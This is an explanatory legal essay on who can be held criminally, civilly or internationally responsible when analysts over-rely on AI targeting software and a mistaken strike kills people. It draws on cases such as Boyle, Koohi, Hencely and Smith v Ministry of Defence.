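Even a correct accuracy rate may not show how a model will perform in new circumstances, because the rate comes from a sample of data. The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) makes this point in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, where AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems. Bo adds that many states acknowledge how hard it is to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting.

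How much control a person has depends largely on how much time they have. According to CSET, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output was the same, each person was handling 100 times as much. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how systems that produce thousands of suggestions change the number of decisions operators must make. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that attacks at this speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible.

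Someone who blames the operator can reply that rejecting a label takes only a second, so the safe response for an analyst with no time to check is to refuse to confirm it. This is a good argument where the software offers an "unclear" button and the army accepts its use. It is weaker where every refusal might let a real missile carrier escape, or where commanders judge analysts by how many targets they clear.

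Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent Israeli officers had no time to verify the targets Lavender marked, the resulting deaths are examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. That puts more of the blame on whoever set the procedure.

### When is a mistaken strike a war crime?

Criminal liability depends partly on the accused's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element or mens rea. Article 30 of the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it, or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the court has interpreted the knowledge requirement strictly, as a high degree of certainty about the outcome.

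The analyst who confirmed the "missile carrier" label thought the van was a weapon. That is a mistake of fact, as when a soldier attacks a vehicle they believe is an enemy tank. The analyst did not mean to attack a civilian or know that the strike would kill one, so an honest mistake like this is usually not a war crime, even though the false belief came from a machine.

A prosecutor might answer that the analyst knew the software made mistakes. An analyst who confirms 100 labels, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, can be more than 99% sure that at least one is wrong. But a charge normally concerns a particular attack, and the analyst can still be 95% sure of each label. A commander who authorises a whole campaign is closer to knowing that mistaken labels will kill civilians. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system,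 so courts had not tested that argument.

Lawyers disagree about recklessness, which means seeing a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. The ICC statute does not generally accept it as enough. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, counts recklessness as sufficient for the war crime of attacking civilians. The UN tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars took the same view. The result can therefore depend on which law applies:

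| What the analyst thought about the van | ICC's usual rule | Yugoslavia tribunal's approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It is civilian, and I want it hit" | Enough | Enough |
| "It is almost certainly civilian" | Enough | Enough |
| "It may well be civilian, but I'll accept that" | Usually not enough | Enough |
| Nothing, though a careful analyst would have had doubts | Not enough | Not enough |
| "I have checked, and it is a missile carrier" | Not enough | Not enough |

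Over-reliance usually belongs in the fourth row. Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), favours including recklessness because it would better capture people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But it concludes that most people working with such machines would not meet even this lower standard, because the machine changes the conditions in which they think. A reckless person has to notice the risk, and an operator who fully trusts the machine may not, so a crime becomes harder to prove as over-reliance increases.

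Some lawyers accept this result. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, argues that if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody can or should be criminally liable for what an autonomous weapon does. Coco is more open to change and suggests that lowering the threshold to negligence could make people liable for taking too little care in designing or using AI. That would cover the analyst who never opened the second image, but it could also send a tired analyst to prison for a lapse the army's schedule had made likely.

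The present rules may also reward ignorance. Kwik (2026), in *I Plead Ignorance*, models what the user of an autonomous weapon knows after an incident that killed civilians. If the user investigates and finds that the weapon misidentifies people, using it again may be criminal, but a user who does not investigate can go on believing that the incident was a freak accident. Kwik concludes that the law gives users a perverse incentive to neglect their duty to monitor their weapons. Armies could have the same incentive with decision-support software, because measuring how many wrong labels their analysts accept creates evidence that commanders knew of the danger. A requirement that made this measurement compulsory would remove the option to skip it.

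An operator can also commit a crime by failing to act. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022), Coco imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that attacks a bus full of civilians instead, while an operator who could suspend the attack does nothing. The example leaves open whether the operator failed to perceive the risk or foresaw it and carried on. Coco thinks a user may be criminally responsible if they realise what is happening, have a duty to stop it and deliberately do not intervene. An analyst who notices the water company's name after confirming the label, and says nothing while there is still time to call off the strike, would be in a similar position.

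### The duty to verify a target

The law of war also requires forces to take precautions, regardless of anyone's state of mind. Under Article 57 of the 1977 protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which would bind states that have not ratified the protocol. Breaching the duty is unlawful but not by itself a crime that the ICC can try.

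This duty falls more clearly on the commander than on the analyst, because the commander decides on the attack and the analyst only supplies a label. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate intelligence about targets, and must direct troops to use the available technical means to identify targets. A commander who relies on the analyst's confirmation therefore needs some reason to think the analyst can catch errors.

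Most discussion of precautions with these systems has focused on the human operator. Wolf points out that errors can enter much earlier. Someone first decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, which method to sort them with and which features to look for. An operator then confirms or rejects a result, and the force may still have to identify and locate the target before attacking. Wolf argues that forces must take precautions at every stage, because carelessness at one stage can undo good work at another. For example, analysts might carefully establish that a factory is military, but a pilot ordered to fly very high might then bomb a similar factory nearby.

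Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean what is practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs, rather than everything possible. Suppose a trial of the vehicle software shows that giving analysts three minutes for each contact, instead of 90 seconds, would halve the over-reliance rate from 40% to 20%. If 5% of labels are wrong, analysts would accept 10 wrong labels in every 1,000 contacts instead of 20. The extra time would total 25 hours, or two and a half hours for each error prevented. That delay seems easy to justify for a building that will still be there tomorrow, but much harder for a launcher that is about to fire. A commander who has never seen the over-reliance rate cannot weigh the delay against the errors it would prevent.

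Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that AI decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because people regard them as mere aids. The joint targeting cycle is the process by which armed forces find, select, approve and attack targets, then assess the results. Using reports of Israel's operations since October 2023, they argue that the software is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement. They are most concerned about the combination of speed, system errors and cognitive biases, because each can weaken the check meant to correct the others.

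The case study relies on disputed facts, since Israel says its analysts examine each target independently. If they do, the software adds little risk at that stage. But armies usually adopt such software to save time, and an army that repeated all the old checks would save much less.

### When does a commander answer for subordinates?

International law can hold commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, as Coco describes it, the commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, known or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them. Under the ICC statute, military commanders meet the knowledge requirement if they knew or "should have known" of the crimes, which is easier to prove than intent.

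The doctrine of command responsibility is weak in cases of over-reliance because it generally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. An analyst who makes an honest mistake has not committed a crime, so the commander has none to answer for, even if they set a pace that made the mistake almost inevitable.

Treating the software as the subordinate would not solve the problem. Coco doubts that software can be a subordinate, because it is a tool that cannot form criminal intent, and controlling a tool differs from commanding people. Scharf and Bazzy (2025), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, nevertheless want judges to adapt the principles of command responsibility to decision-support systems, and prefer this to liability without fault. Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would shift the burden of producing evidence to those with superior responsibility.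 Commanders might then have to show how they had tested the checks they relied on. This would reduce the advantage of staying ignorant, but the accused would have to supply evidence that prosecutors normally have to find.

A commander can also be guilty directly. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure for results, the general dismisses concerns about the weapon and uses it in a city, where it destroys a school. If recklessness is enough, the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator. Under the ICC's usual rule, a prosecutor would have to show that the weapon was nearly certain to hit civilians, and a few earlier mistakes might not prove that.

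Another way to hold the commander responsible is to treat the operator as the commander's innocent instrument. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* gives the example of a woman who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put it in his father's tea. Only the mother is guilty. The ICC statute likewise covers crimes committed "through another person", whether or not that person is criminally responsible. Coco hesitates to apply this to an AI system because it isn't a person, but that objection doesn't apply to a human analyst. A commander who knew that a label was false and passed it to an unsuspecting analyst for confirmation might therefore be guilty through the analyst. A commander who merely hurried the analyst would not be guilty in this way, because the commander must still have a guilty mind.

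### Gaps, crumple zones and many hands

People can deserve moral blame for acts that are not crimes, but some philosophers think that a machine's mistake can leave nobody even morally to blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, Andreas Matthias first used the term for autonomous machines in 2004. Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

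Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it does once it acts autonomously. The commanding officer does not choose the weapon's targets. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

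Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines that act on their own, so their arguments apply only partly to decision-support software. A person still approves the strike, even if they have little time or information. Unpredictability is also only a partial excuse. The customer could foresee that analysts would accept some wrong labels, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would mistake this particular van for a missile carrier. Blame can therefore fall on the earlier decision to field the software without a working check, much as a driver who sets out exhausted is to blame for falling asleep at the wheel.

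Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a different problem, in which the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel misled operators about whether a valve had closed. Bo cites studies of similar aviation accidents, in which control had shifted to automated systems but responsibility stayed with the pilot. After the USS John S. McCain collision, too, the Navy punished the ship's officers but not the people responsible for its touch screens.

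Elish's idea is most useful as a warning to investigators who work mainly from logs of what operators did. It does not show that every operator who takes the blame is a scapegoat. An analyst who ignored a clear second image, for example, had a good deal of control.

Blame can also be hard to assign when many people are involved, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Programmers, data labellers, testers, analysts and commanders may each contribute a little to a wrong strike. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe how this happens even without AI. The person who prepares the target can feel that the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate of casualties, while the commander can believe that the estimate was good. AI adds more people to the process, and Coco notes that it also adds vast training datasets that no single person fully knows.

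Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, replies that human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake and go unpunished, so a gap created by machines should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable, and suspects that what gets called a "mistake" is often a failure of the whole system. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps, because armies lack statistics on human targeting errors and human and machine errors are now closely linked.

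Heller is right that blame needs a baseline, because in experiments on automation bias people made some of the same errors without a machine. But he compares how many mistakes go unpunished, not whether someone could have prevented them cheaply. Software that halved the number of wrong strikes would be an improvement even if nobody could be punished for the rest, but a customer that could have prevented half of the remaining wrong strikes with a better screen would still bear some blame.

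### How much of a decision belongs to the operator?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure the operator's share of an outcome. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. If *Y* is the machine's label and *Z* is the final decision, the operator's share is

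Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who does not know the label, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty for someone who does. If an analyst confirms every label, anyone who knows the label also knows the decision, so the analyst's share is zero. If the analyst's decisions are unrelated to the labels, the share is 100%.

Suppose the vehicle software labels half of all contacts military and half civilian, and an analyst reverses one label in ten of each kind. The final decisions are also split evenly, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. For someone who knows the label, the uncertainty is

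−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

The analyst's share is therefore about 47%. If the analyst reverses only one label in 100, it falls to about 8%.

Douer and Meyer model a weapon that classifies objects, a fifth of which are real targets. A rational operator's share of the responsibility falls below 20% when the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only stop it. They conclude that policies that simply keep a human in the loop are misleading, and that falsely calling operators responsible may expose them to unjustified legal liability.

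These results assume that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how well the machine performs. The model also assumes stable conditions and leaves out time, so it does not directly capture the difference between having 90 seconds and an hour to decide. It gives an average over many decisions and cannot divide responsibility for a particular strike.

An older measure that Douer and Meyer describe does apply to single events. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would have decided the outcome. Suppose three reviewers all approve a strike. If any one of them could have vetoed it, *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If only two approvals were needed, one other vote would have to change first, so *N* is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. On this measure, giving more people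 a veto does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

Neither measure shows how much an operator is to blame. An analyst who tosses a coin for every contact has a 100% causal share under the ResQu model but is useless. An analyst who confirms every label without looking has a share of zero, even though checking would have been easy and was their job. Neglect can therefore reduce an operator's causal share while increasing their blame. When the score is low, it is still necessary to establish whether the system prevented the operator from contributing or the operator chose not to.

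### When is an operator still at fault?

A bad requirement does not excuse an operator who knew about a danger and had a real chance to avoid it. Suppose the software warns that a target record is ten years old. The analyst reads the warning and has an hour before the strike to check a recent image, which is one click away, but confirms the target without opening the image. The warning was enough for this analyst to see the problem, even if the customer set no limit on over-reliance and the testers never planted an outdated record.

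The same warning counts for much less if it appears on 150 of the 160 contacts in a shift. An analyst who investigated each one would never finish, and would probably have learned that most were harmless. Investigators therefore need to know whether the warning was on the screen, how often it appeared, and what happened to analysts who acted on it.

Operators are also at fault if they bypass a safeguard for convenience, for example by entering "civilian" every time to make the software reveal its label. An analyst who realises that nobody can check contacts properly at the planned pace should report it. A junior analyst who stays silent deserves some blame, though probably not much if earlier complaints achieved nothing.

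Once the analyst has reported the problem, the commander can no longer claim ignorance. A commander who then keeps the same pace for targets that could wait until the next day is more to blame for the resulting errors than the analysts who make them. If higher headquarters set the pace and the commander objected, much of that blame belongs to headquarters.

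## Can the buyer or the supplier be held liable?

The family of the man killed in the water company's van would gain little by suing the analyst or the commander, who could not pay much. They would do better to sue the government that bought the labelling software or the company that supplied it. American law makes both suits difficult, and the result depends partly on who died. British judges have been more willing to hear claims about how the military bought its equipment, at least from soldiers.

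### The helicopter hatch

In April 1983 a US Marine Corps helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, partly over the design of the escape hatch, which opened outward and so would not work against water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, an appeals court overturned the award, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

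The justices started from the government's own immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government when its employees' negligence harms them, but it exempts "discretionary" functions, meaning decisions that involve policy judgement. By five votes to four, the court held that choosing a design for military equipment is such a decision, because it can mean giving up some safety for more combat effectiveness. Juries that made contractors pay for designs the government had chosen would be second-guessing the government's choice. Contractors would also raise their prices to cover the risk, so the government would end up paying.

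A supplier therefore has a defence against a claim over a design defect if it can show that:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

### What if the specification leaves out the operator?

Suppose the vehicle-labelling software marks an American army truck as an enemy missile carrier. An analyst confirms the label, and a strike kills the soldier driving it. The soldier's family sues the supplier, arguing that a careful designer would have shown analysts a second image. The army's specification required 95% of labels to be correct and left the screen design to the supplier.

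An example in the Boyle judgment helps the family. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both demands. An accuracy figure is much like a cooling capacity, since the supplier could have delivered both 95% accuracy and a second image. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the point in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, where the majority wrote that suppliers would generally not have the Boyle defence if the specifications did not address the defect.

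The supplier would reply that the army did more than write a specification. Its officials may have looked at drawings of the screen, watched analysts use a prototype and approved the final design. The Boyle majority rejected a rule that would have limited the defence mainly to contractors who took little part in the design. It reasoned that an official can make a real policy judgement when approving a contractor's design. If the army saw a version with a second image and turned it down because it slowed analysts, the supplier has a good argument.

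An official's signature alone should not be enough to protect the supplier. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in Boyle, feared that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. Lower courts have taken some account of this concern. In Trevino v. General Dynamics (1989), a case about Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that an official's signature on a contractor's drawings did not by itself establish the defence. The family's case may therefore depend on the minutes of a design review. If the minutes record a discussion of how analysts would check labels, the supplier can argue that the army made a choice, but if the army's reviewers discussed only accuracy, the omission looks like the supplier's own.

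It is easier for the supplier to prove that the software conformed to the specification, at least on the day of delivery. The software labelled 95% of the test images correctly, which was all the specification required. But suppliers keep changing AI after delivery. If an update moved the confidence display to a second screen and nobody in the army reviewed the change, the supplier can hardly claim that the army approved the design the analyst was using.

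The duty to warn covers only risks that the supplier knew about and the government did not. A supplier probably need not tell the Pentagon that people over-rely on machines, since the Pentagon's own guidance discusses trust in AI. It would have to disclose, for example, if analysts in its own trials accepted 60% of wrong labels, or if the model confused water tankers with missile carriers at dusk. The court required such warnings because a contractor that could withhold them without being liable might do so to protect the contract.

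The condition gives suppliers less reason to look for dangers. A company that never tests its software with analysts has no alarming result to disclose. Brennan complained that the defence would cover even an obvious and easily fixed defect, as long as the contractor had missed it and the specifications were precise enough. The majority thought it unwise to expose contractors to liability unless they identified every design defect, because that would discourage them from helping with design. This worry is fair for obscure defects, but weaker for those that would show up in a trial of how people use a screen, because such trials are ordinary engineering.

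Suppliers of commercial products have less protection. In Boyle the justices imagined an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and happens to get hatches that open outward. The government has no significant interest in that feature, so the manufacturer has no special defence. The same reasoning would apply to a language model that the Pentagon buys off the shelf, because the supplier could not say that the government chose the design.

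A defendant that loses the defence could still win the case, because the family would have to prove negligence, including that the missing image probably caused the death. In the experiments on automation bias, a failing aid accounted for most mistakes of some kinds but only a minority of others. A court deciding whether causation is more likely than not might therefore find it in one case and reject it in another.

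### Iran Air Flight 655

Relatives of people who died when the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner sued the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. They accused the Navy of negligence and the companies of defective design. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The claim against the government failed because the Federal Tort Claims Act has another exception, for "combatant activities" in time of war. The judges held that the exception did not require a formal declaration of war and applied whether or not the crew had been careless. They gave three main reasons for the exception. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. War harms so many innocent people that compensating only the victims of negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish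 service members for mistakes made while defending their own lives.

These reasons fit a crew under attack much better than a company designing a display years earlier. RCA's fear of a lawsuit over a missing altitude indicator would not have made a sailor hesitate to fire. But the judges protected the companies on a different ground, holding that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against in an authorised action, and that a claim against the manufacturers would create such a duty. Aegis might exist partly to protect American sailors, they wrote, but surely not to protect the enemy or people associated with it. They applied this to airline passengers because the aircraft had left an airport that the Iranian military also used, was flying near a combat zone and had not identified itself to the ship as civilian.

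On that reasoning, the van driver's family would probably lose against the software company too, however bad the screen was. The family of the American soldier in the truck would have a better chance, because the judges did not rule out that a weapons manufacturer owes a duty to its own side.

### A soldier's suit against a contractor

Hencely v. Fluor makes it less certain that a court would decide Koohi the same way today. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when a Taliban bomber attacked Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services on the base. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. An appeals court threw out Hencely's suit, holding that contractors could not be sued over work integrated into combat activities under military command. The U.S. Supreme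 Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three and let the suit continue, without deciding whether Fluor was liable.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the combatant-activities exception protects the government's decisions. Even if protecting those decisions can justify blocking suits against contractors, it does so only when the conduct at issue was the military's own. A relative of someone on Flight 655 could now argue that the missing altitude indicator was RCA's decision, since RCA's managers defended leaving it out partly on the grounds that the Navy had never asked for it.

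Contractors could answer that Hencely was an American soldier suing over supervision on an American base. His case did not test the Ninth Circuit's view that nobody owes a duty of care to the target of an attack, and the majority did not mention Koohi. The decision to fire on the airliner in Koohi was also plainly the Navy's. Both arguments are reasonable, and it would take another case to settle which is right.

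The ruling also matters for AI sold as a service. If a company's engineers work alongside analysts and ignore the army's instructions about updates, the company cannot escape a suit just because the work took place in a war zone. If the engineers did exactly what the army ordered, a 1940 Supreme Court decision, Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction, would still protect the company.

### Claims against the US government

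The soldier's family could not sue the army. Since Feres v. United States in 1950, American courts have refused claims against the government for injuries arising from military service. The rule has no basis in the words of the statute, which excludes only combatant activities in wartime. The justices have defended it by arguing that the government's relationship with its troops is a federal matter, that service members receive disability and death benefits, and that lawsuits would involve judges in sensitive military affairs and damage discipline.

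The rule applies even far from the battlefield. Cameron Beck, an Air Force staff sergeant, was riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van in front of him and killed him. Lower courts dismissed his widow's claim under Feres, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States* (2025). Thomas objected that Beck had not been on duty. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Feres was hard to justify but wanted Congress to change it. In 2019 Congress had allowed payments for some medical malpractice claims but left the rest of the rule unchanged.

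Outside combat, a civilian who sued over a bad requirement would face the exception for discretionary functions, which protects the government even when officials abuse their discretion. In Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception does not apply if a statute, regulation or policy specifies what officials must do. A Pentagon rule that every programme *must* measure how often operators accept wrong outputs could therefore matter in court as well as in an audit, while advice that programmes *should* consider operators would probably make no difference. The person who drafted the requirement is unlikely to be held personally liable, because US law generally substitutes the government as defendant when someone sues a federal employee over their work.

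### The British tank

During the Iraq war a British Challenger tank fired on another British tank, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and seriously injuring two of his comrades. The survivors and Allbutt's widow sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence, but did not criticise the crew that fired. They argued that the ministry should have fitted the tanks with devices for telling friend from foe, and with equipment showing crews exactly where they were and where they were aiming. They also said it should have given soldiers better training in recognising vehicles.

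The ministry relied on combat immunity, a rule that prevents courts from hearing negligence claims about what forces do in battle. In *Smith and another v Ministry of Defence* (2013), four of the seven UK Supreme Court justices interpreted the rule narrowly, holding that it covers actual or imminent fighting but not failures in buying equipment or training people long before the fighting starts. The tank claims and the claims about soldiers who died in lightly protected Snatch Land Rovers could go to trial, but the court did not find the ministry liable for any of the deaths.

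A British soldier's family could use the same approach against a ministry that bought AI without considering its operators. They could accept that the analyst did nothing wrong and argue that the ministry should have tested the screen or given analysts enough practice at spotting the software's mistakes. The ministry's best defence would be that it had weighed faster targeting against more checking and chosen speed. When the majority discussed the human-rights claims over the Land Rovers, it warned courts to stay out of high-level decisions closely linked to policy and not to impose unrealistic duties on the ministry. But a ministry that never considered the matter would struggle to call that omission a policy decision.

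The dissenters would have stopped the tank claims. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), Lord Mance thought all the claims were unsuitable for a court to resolve. The ruling worried people in Parliament. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Hope of Craighead* (2013), Lord Hope, who wrote the leading judgment, stressed that combat immunity was still part of the law. A few months later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence Reform Bill* (2014), Lord Craig proposed letting ministers grant immunity to defence contractors after publishing a report on how this would affect equipment purchases. Since 2021, a statute has barred most injury claims from overseas operations after six years, which could be a problem for families who learn only later what a requirement left out.

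The decisions leave different people with very different prospects:

| Who was harmed | Claim against the government | Claim against the supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American service member | Barred by Feres if the injury arose from military service | Possible, unless the supplier meets the Boyle conditions |
| Foreign civilian in an American strike | Barred by the exception for combatant activities | Failed in Koohi; Hencely gives claimants a new argument |
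| British service member | Possible for earlier failures in equipment or training | Not at issue in Smith |

Smith did not decide whether the ministry owes foreign civilians any duty when it buys equipment, so the outcome of a claim by the van driver's family would be uncertain in Britain too.

### State responsibility

The van driver's own government can also make a claim under international law. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of a state's armed forces count as its own, even when soldiers exceed their orders, and nobody has to identify a guilty individual. The responsible state owes full reparation, which can include compensation.

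A claim against the attacking state avoids the problem of proving what the analyst or commander was thinking, but the injured state still has to show a breach. A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful, so the injured state would have to show, for example, that the attacking state did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The missing requirement would then be useful evidence, because an army that relied on analysts to catch errors and never found out whether they could would find it difficult to argue that it took every feasible precaution. Failure to carry out a required legal review of a new weapon could be a separate breach. But if the army took all feasible care and the strike still went wrong, there may be no responsibility at all.

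Enforcement is the weak point, since the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. Iran filed a case over Flight 655 on 17 May 1989 and submitted its full written argument the following year (Islamic Republic of Iran, 1990). One of the judges in Koohi noted in 1992 that the United States had paid the passengers' estates while making a point of not admitting wrongdoing. In 1996 the two governments settled the case before the court had ruled on who was right. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranians who died, to families who had got nothing from the American courts.

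Crootof proposes building on state responsibility with a new category of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when nobody has committed a crime. This would help victims, but its effect on purchasing would depend on who bore the cost. If the treasury paid, the office that wrote the requirement might barely be affected.

### Could a developer commit a war crime?

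Software developers make decisions that soldiers used to make. Rethinking SLIC quotes the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who point out that a highly autonomous weapon could partly or fully replace combat personnel in their traditional roles. When a programmer decides in advance what counts as a missile carrier, it seems odd that only the people who fire the weapon can be held criminally liable.

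Suppliers have been convicted of war crimes. In 1946 a British military court found Bruno Tesch and a colleague guilty because their firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and they knew the camp was using it to murder people. A developer who deliberately trained software to label ambulances as military vehicles, knowing that an army would attack them, could be guilty on similar grounds.

Analysts' over-reliance on a system would be weak grounds for convicting its developer of aiding a war crime. Aiding normally requires that someone else committed the crime, and an analyst who makes an honest mistake has not. The developer must also have the required state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires helpers to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other tribunals have accepted knowledge. A company that merely suspects analysts will confirm too many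 labels has neither that purpose nor that knowledge. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes similar hurdles for fully autonomous weapons, in both criminal and civil law.

Timing is another obstacle. War crimes have to be connected to an armed conflict, and developers usually finish a weapon years before anyone uses it. But this is less of an obstacle with AI. A company that updates a model during a war, after seeing reports of mistaken strikes, is acting during the conflict and knows much more about the consequences. Even then, the International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so prosecutors would need to show what a particular engineer or executive knew.

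### Contracts, ratings and inquiries

If software doesn't meet the terms of its contract, an army can usually reject it, have the supplier correct it or pay less, without going to court. But if those terms required only 95% accuracy and the software achieves that, the supplier hasn't breached the contract, however many of the software's errors the analysts accept as correct. Under standard American contract terms, an army that has accepted the software generally can't reverse that decision, except in cases of hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes.

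A warranty can fill part of the gap. American terms for commercial products have long included a promise that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. If the contract describes "software for labelling vehicles", the product can serve that purpose without anyone checking its labels. The army would have a much stronger claim over a screen that makes checking impossible if the contract described "software for analysts who must confirm 40 labels an hour before a strike". The same terms limit the supplier's liability for the wider consequences of a defect after acceptance, so the army would have to negotiate separately for any larger payment.

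An indemnity is a promise by the supplier or the army to cover the other's costs when a third party makes a claim. Since 1958, US law has allowed the government to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. A broad indemnity of this kind gives the supplier less reason to be careful. The army could limit this effect by excluding dangers that the supplier knew about and did not disclose. This exclusion would write the warning condition from Boyle into the contract, where it would apply whoever the victim is.

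American agencies rate contractors' performance and consult the ratings when choosing between bidders, so a poor rating can hurt a supplier without any lawsuit. But an official who rates the vehicle software on accuracy and delivery dates will give it good marks. The rating will reflect operators' over-reliance on the software only if the contract addressed it or somebody recorded it during use.

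Inspectors and legislatures can go beyond the contract and examine the buyer. The Pentagon's inspector general did so with the Army's IVAS headset. In Britain, the public inquiry into the Iraq war, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the ministry had been slow to provide better-protected patrol vehicles. It also found that responsibility within the ministry for identifying such equipment gaps was unclear. This is very close to the question of who should have written the missing requirement, which the courts did not answer in the tank and Land Rover cases. But inquiries cannot order compensation, and this one reported seven years after British combat operations in Iraq had ended.

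### Does immunity make suppliers careless?

Critics think immunity encourages suppliers to neglect safety, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a supplier could spend $400,000 on operator trials and a better screen, which would cut the chance of a $10 million judgment from 8% to 2%. The expected saving is $600,000, more than the improvements cost. If legal defences would defeat nine claims out of ten, the expected saving falls to $60,000, far less than they cost. The VFW (2026), an American veterans' organisation, welcomed the Hencely ruling as restoring a way for injured service members to hold contractors to account.

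Critics also object that judges, rather than Congress, created the defence. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) notes that the majority opinion seems inconsistent with the usual views of Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote it and generally disliked judge-made federal law. Brennan pointed out that contractors had long campaigned for such protection, but Congress had not granted it.

Supporters of immunity reply that the customer would pay for the damages anyway through higher prices. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their prices and approach to risk after Hencely. But suppliers that compete still have an incentive to make safer products, because a company with a safer screen expects to pay less in damages and can bid less. The incentive is weaker when only one company can do the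 work, or when the government reimburses the company's costs.

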